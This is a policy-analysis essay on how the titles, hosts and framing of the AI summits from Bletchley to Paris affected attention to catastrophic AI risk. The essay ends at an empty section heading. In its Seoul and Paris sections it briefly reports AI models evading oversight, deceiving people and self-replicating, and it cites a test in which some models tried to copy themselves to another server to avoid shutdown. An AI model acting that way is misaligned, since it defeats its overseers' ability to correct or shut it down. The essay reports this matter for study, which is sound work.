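# How the names, framing and hosts of international forums affect which AI risks are governed

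## How a forum's name, mandate and host can decide what it discusses

Since 2023 governments have held yearly international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), and the host and title have changed each time. The United Kingdom held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, France held the AI Action Summit in 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*).

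The subject matter has changed too. Governments usually end a summit by endorsing a declaration, which is not legally binding. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Embassy of India in Belgrade has published in full, does not contain the word "risk". New participants cannot fully explain this change, because 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley also endorsed the New Delhi text 27 months later (Nigeria and Türkiye are the exceptions). Either the new titles and hosts helped cause the change, or the states' interests had already shifted and the titles followed.

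A forum is any recurring international meeting or standing body in which governments discuss a subject, whether or not it is based on a treaty. Its mandate is the agreed text that sets out its purpose and what it may discuss. Its agenda is the list of subjects that one particular meeting formally takes up, so a subject can fall within the mandate for years without reaching an agenda. The host is the country that organises a meeting. It usually also holds the presidency, which means it chairs the meeting and steers the negotiations. At the AI summits, the host also chooses the title, the themes and most of the guests. Framing means presenting a subject so that only some of its aspects count as the problem.

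### What counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. Researchers can't estimate the probability of such events from past frequencies, so they ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three. For each of 24 risks in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant,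 for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things without a price, such as democratic institutions.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are. They gave the highest estimates to dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.5%) and to cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%). When they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

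A loss of $100 billion is far easier to imagine than a million deaths, and some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so this result should not be read as 18 separate one-in-ten chances of mass death. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold (800 million deaths, in one case) produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The experts in their study had no track record as forecasters, some had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The study does support the more modest claim that many people who work on these risks think several of them are serious enough to need government action. They rated governments and regulators, along with the developers of general-purpose AI, as most responsible for acting.

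Whether the New Delhi summit covered catastrophic risk also depends on how broadly the term is defined. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% roughly match its themes, which included energy-efficient AI, retraining workers and wider access to computing resources. The other two, dangerous capabilities and weapons, match none. Under the study's wide definition, the summit replaced some catastrophic risks with others, though the governments wrote about the new ones mostly as opportunities. If the term covers only mass deaths or worse, the governments left it out. This narrower definition is more useful for comparing forums because it singles out harms that no later meeting could reverse.

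Experts do not agree on an order of priority either. When Saeri and colleagues let every participant name three top concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, cyberattacks and weapons, got only 26.8%. Whoever sets a forum's priorities therefore has a good deal of room to choose, and a host can put another risk first without contradicting an expert consensus.

### Four ways in which a name or a host could matter

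The classic account of that choice is *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of E. E. Schattschneider's book *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960). Schattschneider argued that any society has far more possible conflicts than its politics has room for. Conflicts therefore compete with each other, and every institution favours some over others: "organization is the mobilization of bias". On this account, an unrelated subject that takes away the public's attention is a greater threat to a cause than opponents who argue against it. A summit can therefore neglect catastrophic AI risks because other subjects fill the programme, even if no government denies that AI could be catastrophic.

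Schattschneider was writing about American parties and elections, and diplomats pay much closer attention than voters do. He also didn't claim to have proved his argument. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957), an address that gave an earlier version of it, presents it as a way of looking at politics, to be judged by what it helps people see. Applied to international forums, it helps identify four places where a name or a host could make a difference.

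A forum's name, themes and host affect what it discusses partly by affecting who attends. Governments decide which officials should handle an invitation largely from the meeting's title and themes. A government has reason to send people who work on weapons, intelligence or public health to a meeting about safety, while an invitation to one about growth and access will more likely go to a ministry for the digital economy. The ministry then writes the delegation's instructions, and a delegate without instructions on engineered pathogens cannot easily agree to a sentence about them, whatever their private view. The host's choice of outside guests also affects the discussion, since company executives, scientists and campaigners ask for different things.

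There is little direct evidence that a forum's name, mandate and host decide what it discusses. One indirect sign is the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper containing a draft of the New Delhi declaration. The Council's secretariat sent the draft to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, so the EU handled the declaration as digital policy. However, the secretariat might well have sent a text about AI safety to the same officials.

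The host can also decide which subjects can be discussed. Schattschneider argued that the simplest way to stop a conflict from developing is to provide no arena for it. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth with social good. A delegate who wanted to discuss the loss of human control over AI would have had to raise it under trustworthiness. A host can discourage discussion of a subject without forbidding it by leaving it off the list, because whoever raises it must first explain why it belongs.

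In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz built this idea into a general theory. They argued that power has a second face, which people exercise by keeping disputes from arising rather than by winning open ones. The result became known as a "nondecision". Nondecisions are hard to study because a researcher has to observe something that did not happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique in the *American Political Science Review*, added that the idea conflates deliberate control behind the scenes with the ordinary bias of an organisation, which nobody in particular intends. If the host of an AI summit removes catastrophic risk from a draft programme, other governments can contest that choice, but they have no such opportunity when the topic is missing because the host built the programme around development and never thought about catastrophic risk.

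Even when a forum is allowed to discuss a subject, the way the subject is framed affects what people do about it. In the standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable, in order to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents, and one way to detect a frame is to check which keywords are present or missing.

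Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One response would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

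This is strong evidence that wording alone can change choices, but weaker evidence about diplomats, who have time, advisers and instructions from their capitals. Entman accepts that a frame in a text may not influence its readers, who bring their own ideas to it. Another effect, which he takes from the sociologist William Gamson, may be more relevant to diplomacy: once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility. A minister who talks of catastrophe at a summit about "impact" may be taken less seriously as a result.

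The third advantage is writing the first draft. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg gives the fullest account of this in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006). He argues that states give powers to a chair because they cannot do without one. With dozens of parties and many linked issues, the agenda becomes overcrowded or unstable. States also hide what they would accept, for fear that others will exploit it, so negotiations can fail even when there is a deal that everyone would prefer to no deal. The chair solves the first problem by deciding what comes up and in what order. It solves the second by hearing each state's real limits in private and writing a single negotiating text that they can converge on.

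A chair can also use these powers for its own interests. If it knows what each state will accept, it can draft whichever of several possible agreements it prefers. It also controls, in Tallberg's phrase, "who gets to say what, when, how and to what effect". If the draft has no sentence on catastrophic risk, a state that wants one has to ask for it, persuade the others, and perhaps give something up in return. Under a consensus rule, under which governments adopt a text only if no participating state objects, a single state can keep the sentence out. If the draft already includes the sentence, a single state can still get it removed, but only by objecting openly.

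A draft of the New Delhi declaration is good evidence that its substance was settled before the ministers met. The Council of the EU's draft is dated 10 February 2026, nine days before the summit, and matches the final declaration almost word for word. The later changes only corrected grammar and spelling and added the list of signatories. The cover page describes the draft as revised, so real bargaining may have taken place earlier, and it does not name a drafter. The draft therefore does not show how much of the text reflected India's preferences.

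A chair can do only so much with these powers. Tallberg's article is purely theoretical, and he tested the theory mainly on the European Union, where chairs have detailed rules and a large staff to support them. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) found in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators* that a chair in the UN climate talks can go beyond its procedural role only if the parties consent, and that they consent when they trust the chair to be competent and to act in everyone's interest. So a chair can choose among outcomes that all the parties would tolerate, but it cannot impose one that an important party rejects.

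Finally, what the host counts as success can affect what a summit discusses. Summits are expensive and public, so the government paying for one wants a result to announce on the last day, and its officials will spend their time on getting that result. In 2023 the British government said the Bletchley Declaration had met its objectives by "establishing shared agreement and responsibility on the risks" (quoted in McCarron, *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*). In 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the New Delhi summit a "grand success" and pointed to more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. A government that measures success by agreement on risks needs a text about them, but one that measures it by investment does not, and might reasonably worry that such a text would put investors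 off.

Both statements came after the event, and politicians tend to praise whatever outcome they get. The British statement is stronger evidence of prior intent, because the responsible minister also reported to the UK Parliament on each of the objectives set for the summit.

### The view that interests decide

All this assumes that procedure affects outcomes, but most scholars of bargaining have assumed it doesn't. Tallberg describes their usual approach, which treats negotiators as formally equal and explains the outcome by their power, their preferences, their information and what they can get without a deal. If that is right, a forum's chair and title don't help explain the outcome.

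The argument for applying it to AI is roughly as follows. Countries volunteer to host because they want something, so a summit's title mostly reflects what the host government wanted that year. The host also needs important guests and will avoid a title that keeps them away. Both the United States and the United Kingdom changed governments between Bletchley and New Delhi. If the new leaders cared less about catastrophic risk, a host could drop it from the title without driving them away, and the subject would have received less attention under the old title too. Any state that objected could also have refused to sign, but almost none of the Bletchley countries did.

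I find the last step the weakest. (A refusal to sign costs something.)

Objecting to an omission annoys the host, and a government may not think it worth the trouble when the text is non-binding. A state that stays silent may therefore care a little about the subject or not at all. This suggests that names and hosts matter most for governments with a weak interest, which would have endorsed a warning if the host had drafted one but will not fight for it otherwise. A state with a strong interest will raise the subject under any title, and a state with no interest will not miss it.

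Two kinds of case can help distinguish the effect of a forum's name, mandate and host from that of its main states' interests. If a risk disappears from the agenda after the host or title changes, while those states' positions stay the same, interests alone cannot explain it. If a risk fades after the states' positions change, while the name and mandate stay the same, that is evidence for the explanation based on interests.

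### Five places to look

Comparing such cases requires a standard that applies both to a summit with no treaty and to a treaty body half a century old. The standard should rely on documents as far as possible, because nondecisions are hard to observe. Looking for evidence in five places is enough for this comparison.

| Place | The risk is present if | It is absent if |
|---|---|---|
| Title | the name covers it, as "safety" covers loss of control | someone has to argue that the name could stretch that far |
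| Mandate | the agreed text on the forum's purpose includes it | each host decides afresh whether to include it |
| Agenda | a meeting gives it a session or an item of its own | speakers raise it only in their speeches or at side events |
| Agreed text | the governments describe the danger in what they adopt | only the chair's summary or a few states mention it |
| Follow-up task | a named person or body must deliver something by a date | the governments promise to keep talking |

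The test for the agreed text is whether governments describe the danger, whatever words they use. The New Delhi declaration refers to "potential security aspects" of AI, which loosely resembles the Bletchley warning, but a reader could not tell from it what might go wrong or how badly.

The five places differ in how strongly they commit a forum to a topic. A host can choose a title without spending anything, and the next host can replace it. A follow-up task needs money, staff and someone whose job depends on finishing it, so it is more likely to outlast a change of host. Bletchley produced both a strong and a weak commitment. The governments there backed a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond the level of the most capable existing ones, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took charge of it. They also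 wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but they gave nobody the job of keeping catastrophic risk on the next summit's agenda.

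## The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the Seoul summit, 2023 to 2024

The idea of a British AI summit predates the British government's interest in catastrophic risk. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that the UK host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman. That summit did not take place. On 7 June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety.

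In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. All three executives signed a one-sentence public statement, published on 30 May, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Accounts of the meeting differ. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives argued that the UK could lead a summit on governing AI. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised the executives by bringing up the risks and invited them to a summit the UK was already planning. The difference matters because critics later accused the companies of shaping the agenda.

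The UK government had its own reasons for hosting the summit. Its press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, presented Brexit as a chance to act faster on AI and advertised the size of the British AI industry. Sunak said he wanted the UK to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

### How the UK narrowed the subject

The summit's title allowed a broad agenda, which the UK government narrowed towards catastrophic risk between June and October 2023. In June the government promised a discussion of the risks of AI "including frontier systems", wording that could cover almost any AI risk. On 4 September it limited the summit to risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse. By the end of October the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, had named two categories of risk, which were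 misuse, for example by someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

According to the same introduction, "AI safety" has no agreed definition, and the one it gives is wide enough to include psychological and economic harm. Under that definition, an AI Safety Summit could have spent both days on biased hiring software, but the host's description of the scope ruled this out. The government wrote that other forums, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe, were better places to address misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. A later host could use the same argument to leave catastrophic risk to other forums.

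The word "frontier" was also contentious. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had founded the Frontier Model Forum, and in September the British government added the word to the name of its AI taskforce. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier" "an undefinable moving-target term" that shielded existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. His complaint fits the Forum's definition better than the government's, because the Forum counted only models that exceed the best existing ones, while the government also included models that match them.

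### The guest list

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, expected about 100 guests. He said that Bletchley Park is small and that the organisers wanted a focused discussion, unlike the huge UN climate conferences. About 150 people came. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and 40 organisations in a group that is mostly technology companies, but no trade unions.

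Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations protested in an open letter to Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. They called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated on remote existential risks while the companies responsible for those risks helped to write the rules (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They wanted it to deal with harms that people already suffer, such as being fired by an algorithm or refused a loan because of their postcode.

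The charge of exclusion was only partly fair. Two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the guest list. But according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, most of the civil society groups in town had no invitation and met at the British Library instead. The unions had the strongest complaint, because the government had excluded them and left mass automation, the subject they knew most about, to other forums.

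Some guests shared the critics' view. On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked in a speech at the US embassy in London whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records disagreement among participants over which risks should come first. The pressure to widen the agenda therefore started before the summit's title or host changed.

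The choice of guests also affected which catastrophic risks came up. Ritchie and colleagues report that some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China accepted the invitation. CSIS observes that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, even though many specialists in Washington worried about attacks by China. Britain had worked hard to bring both the United States and China to the summit, so it had good reason to avoid that argument.

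### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments did include some of the critics' concerns in the declaration. It opens with the benefits of AI and with harms such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content, and calls all of these issues critically important. The fourth paragraph turns to frontier AI, which the governments say could cause serious harm if people deliberately misuse it or if developers fail to control it because its behaviour does not match human intentions. They say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and add that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. The sentence about catastrophic harm comes next and covers both deliberate and accidental harm.

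This identifies the kinds of disaster the governments had in mind, but does not explain how a model might contribute to one or how capable it would have to be before it became too dangerous. The warning was mainly about future systems. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs’ summaries* (2023) show that one of the summit's roundtables dealt entirely with loss of control. Its participants considered current models fairly easy to control, according to CSIS.

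The vague wording probably helped attract a wide range of signatories. The 28 countries included the whole G7 as well as China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Nine of the 28 did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, the groups that had done most of the earlier work on AI policy. New Zealand signed in October 2024.

The declaration's promise about later meetings is weak. The governments resolved to cooperate on frontier risks through existing forums and other initiatives, "including future international AI Safety Summits". The UK Government text makes such summits one possible channel among several and does not require any state to hold one, keep the name or include a session on safety. Sunak (2023) was firmer in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, telling the delegates that they had agreed to a series of international safety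 summits and that South Korea and France would host the next ones, though neither country kept the word "safety" in the title.

According to the UK government's summary, participants agreed to return to several more ambitious ideas at the Korean and French summits. Some wanted to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law, and others wanted governments to test models early in training. A third proposal was that governments might presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, perhaps once it reaches certain capability thresholds. The UK issued this summary in its own name as chair, so the summary committed the next hosts even less than the declaration did.

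### Seoul drops "safety" from the title

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The organisers called it the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists three "critical priorities": safety, innovation and inclusivity (a fair share of AI's benefits for everyone).

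In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, the South Korean president said he was hosting the summit to expand the discussion beyond safety (Yoon, 2024). The dangers he named were a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. He did not mention weapons or loss of control. The wider agenda resembled his government's existing "Digital Bill of Rights", which was based on freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity.

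The Seoul programme reflected both hosts' priorities. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers held one session on AI safety and another on sustainability and resilience. The second covered energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias, most of which the UK had left to other forums six months earlier.

The Seoul summit added inclusivity to the agenda, but its guest list was no more inclusive. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list has 9 academic and civil society organisations, down from 46 at Bletchley, and 18 companies and industry bodies, down from 40. However, the organisers had planned a smaller event, and South Korea held a separate AI Global Forum alongside it. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* calls the main event a "mini summit" and sees some merit in the criticism that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual.

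### Who signed which text

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration and its annex on cooperation in safety science. The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU endorsed the declaration. The annex prepared the way for a network of government safety institutes.

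All ten countries had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, but their Seoul Declaration mentions only a "broad range of risks". It calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". At Bletchley the governments had written of AI Safety Summits, but the Seoul Declaration refers to "AI Summit dialogues" that serve all three goals. This was the closest the series had come to having a mandate.

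The Seoul Ministerial Statement had more signatories; ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative endorsed it. The 27 were all the Bletchley countries except Brazil, China and Ireland (25 of 28), plus Mexico and New Zealand.

China signed neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Ritchie and colleagues write that it refrained from signing the Declaration, but CSIS reports that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it may never have had the chance. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is more informative, because Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting and took part in the talks on safety. The published texts give no reason for the absence. The wording was more demanding than at Bletchley, which may have deterred China, but relations between China and the hosts could equally explain it.

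### The threshold plan

The Ministerial Statement came closer than any other document in the series to specifying what would make an AI model too dangerous. It refers to "severe" risks and does not use the word "catastrophic". Four of its paragraphs explain what the ministers meant and what they planned to do.

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognise that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI within their own borders, and a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. Governments are to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe unless reduced. These thresholds could depend on a model's tendencies, the strength of its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse, the wider system in which it runs, and its reach, as well as its abilities.

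Paragraph 1.3 gives the first example, a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" excludes a model that only repeats textbook information, but the ministers do not say how an evaluator should measure the difference. They connect the danger to existing law by citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

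In paragraph 1.4, the ministers address models that might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without explicit human permission. They include a model's "propensity" to do these things as well as its capability, so evaluators would also have to ask what a model tends to do. The ministers described behaviour that someone could test for, whereas governments at Bletchley had spoken only of "issues of control".

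The statement is narrower than the 2023 Bletchley Declaration in one respect, because it omits cyberattacks, which the declaration named alongside biotechnology, from its examples of severe risk.

In paragraph W3, the ministers say they plan to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The paragraph set a topic and a target date but did not say who would do the work, so the next steps depended largely on France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the same day, announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared" thresholds. The paragraph does not contain the word "shared", and each government could have met its terms by discussing its own thresholds.

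### What the companies promised

On the first day of the summit, the two host governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by 16 companies. Ten were based in the United States or Canada: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Zhipu AI accepted these commitments on severe risk although the Chinese government did not sign the summit's texts.

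*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, has the full terms. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it chose them, with examples. It would also say how it planned to keep the risk below those thresholds. If it could not keep the risk below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Every company was to publish a safety framework covering these commitments by the summit in France.

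These promises are more definite than the governments' because each company knew what it had to publish and when. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive information. The terms include no penalty for breaking the promises.

Ritchie and colleagues note that the promises drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. At Seoul, those three mostly turned existing policies into public pledges, while many of the other companies took on a new task. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined.

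### The two summits compared

The five places set out earlier give a mixed picture.

| Place | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Present: "AI Safety Summit" | Absent: "AI Seoul Summit" |
| Mandate | Absent: later hosts free to choose the subject | Absent: safety is one of three goals, with no duty to discuss catastrophic risk |
| Agenda | Present: misuse and loss of control dominate | Present: one of two ministerial sessions covers frontier risks |
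| Agreed text | Present, in general terms | Present in the ministers' text, absent from the leaders' text |
| Follow-up task | Present: a scientific report under a named chair | Present for companies; the governments' plan has a date but nobody in charge |

The Seoul leaders' declaration was weaker on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley text, but the Seoul Ministerial Statement was considerably stronger. The summit's title could therefore explain the weaker declaration but not the stronger statement. The same ten countries and the EU endorsed both Seoul texts within two days, so their views on AI can hardly have changed in between. A likelier explanation is that leaders signed the broad political message and left the details to their ministers.

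The UK's role as co-host probably explains part of the result. British ministers co-chaired both days. In April 2024 the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* still called Seoul the latest international summit on AI safety, and it named two senior British officials to "spearhead preparations". The threshold plan also took up an idea from the UK's Bletchley summary. Yoon's speech gives little sign that weapons or loss of control were South Korean priorities, although his government planned its own safety institute.

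But the published texts do not name their drafters, so the British influence is an inference. The language could also have become more specific in six months for other reasons. Leading companies had written frameworks that governments could borrow from, and the scientists preparing the report commissioned at Bletchley had published an interim version. Because China decided not to sign, the ministers' text also did not need its approval.

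The governments' interests had changed little as well. Sunak was still prime minister and Joe Biden was still president of the United States, so two governments that had backed the Bletchley warning took part again. The effect of a sympathetic co-host at Seoul therefore cannot be separated from the effect of sympathetic participants. The summit does show that catastrophic risk can stay on the agenda after the title stops referring to it, when at least one of the hosts wants to keep it there. Both the governments' threshold proposals and the companies' safety frameworks were due by the next summit, which the UK would not host.

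## The AI Action Summit in Paris, 2025

France held the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. Both tasks carried over from the Seoul summit were due by then.

### When France chose the title and themes

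France settled the summit's title and themes before the UK changed its government in July 2024 and American voters elected Donald Trump in November, so it cannot have chosen them in response to either event. The UK government already used the name "AI Action Summit" in its closing press release from Seoul, dated 22 May 2024.

France described its preparations for the summit to the other EU governments in a note of 26 November 2024 (Council of the European Union, *AI Action Summit*, 2024). Groups of officials, companies, researchers and campaigners had been working since June on five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

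Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive, led the preparations as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy. In July 2024 she explained the summit's title on a podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She said the word "safety" tends to make people focus on risks and keeps them from being "on the front foot". She wanted "action" because, after two summits, governments had to show that they were not "just meeting to meet". She also opposed any further voluntary commitments, though she planned to take stock of the existing ones. She pointed out that nobody yet knew who would win the US election.

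France had its own reasons for changing the summit's focus. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, traced them to a report by a French government commission that Bouverot had co-chaired. The commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. It also suggested that these risks were used to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI development to the dominant companies, most of them American. As an example, it cited a US rule that made cloud providers report foreigners who trained powerful models on their computers, which it regarded as a way to slow down foreign competitors. France also wanted to protect the French start-up Mistral AI, and had nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing while trying to weaken the Act's restrictions on powerful models.

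Pouget was interpreting French motives from outside, but he published his article in July 2024, before the summit, so its outcome could not have influenced his interpretation.

Some decisions did come after the US election. In the November note, France proposed three main results: a platform to help more countries build and use AI, measures for environmentally sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. None of them concerned severe risks. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a January web page, lists much the same three aims. India's role as co-chair became public only that month, too late to affect the title, although Indian officials had already helped run the working group on governance.

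### Safety within the trust theme

The trust theme left some room for catastrophic risk. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called safety and security "central to trust". It promised work on cybersecurity and on "identifying and controlling the serious risks" of malicious use, and gave more detail about the manipulation of information. Deliberate misuse, one of Bletchley's two categories, therefore stayed in the official programme.

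Loss of control, the other category, did not. Asked about it shortly before the summit, Bouverot said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She called the time of the Bletchley summit "a bit of a science fiction moment" and said the French organisers would work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

This was too strong. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had placed several leading models in a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown, and some tried to copy themselves to another server. An artificial test like this is far from a real loss of control, but it is some evidence about the self-copying that ministers had listed among the severe risks at Seoul. France had endorsed the Seoul text nine months before the Paris summit. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) notes that France had also issued a joint declaration with China in May 2024 that addressed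 existential risks from AI. The French government was willing to sign such language in other settings, but did not want to build its own summit around it.

### What happened to the threshold plan

Most of the visible work on the governments' threshold plan took place at the OECD. In 2024 the OECD held a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI. It asked, among other things, whether the computing power used to train a model is a suitable measure of risk, and what governments should require of systems that exceed a threshold. It also surveyed experts. Two academic researchers and OECD staff presented preliminary results to an expert group that November (OECD, 2025).

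An expert panel discussed thresholds for frontier AI in Paris on 7 February, three days before the summit's main programme began. The OECD's announcement of the panel, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, refers to the ambition from Seoul, but a panel of experts can only compare methods, not commit governments to a threshold. The OECD convened the experts with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the British government renamed the AI Security Institute days later.

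The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, and the summit ended without a joint proposal. Of the 27 countries that had backed the plan at Seoul, 21 endorsed the Paris statement anyway. The published texts do not record a decision to abandon the plan, so this is a fairly clear example of what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision.

The French organisers were only partly responsible. They left the plan out of their main results, but the ministers at Seoul had not put anyone in charge of it, and any of the 27 governments could have brought a proposal to Paris. The British government helped organise the panel but did not get a group of states to agree on a draft.

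### What happened to the company deadline

The companies did better at keeping their promises. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a tracker set up by campaigners. Of the 16 companies that made promises at Seoul, six had fully kept them by the deadline, which was tied to the Paris summit, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025), the group behind the tracker, named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, France's best-known AI company, among those that had not met every part of the promise.

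*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a more generous count. It found that twelve companies had published safety policies by March, when 20 companies had made the promise. METR counted published policies, while The Midas Project checked whether companies had done everything they promised.

On either count, the company promises fared much better than the threshold plan, although the same host inherited both. The promises were more definite, and outsiders could check them. This gives some support to the idea that a task with a named owner can continue even when the host is indifferent to it. The support is limited because three of the companies had such frameworks before Seoul and would probably have kept them anyway.

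CSIS found that none of the companies presented their frameworks at the event, and that those that spoke talked about innovation and new products. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city. The closest thing in the official programme to a review of the promises made at Seoul was probably a panel run by the EU's AI Office, which the European Commission said would include an update on the EU's codes of practice. But that panel concerned the EU's own rules for AI.

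### The Paris statement

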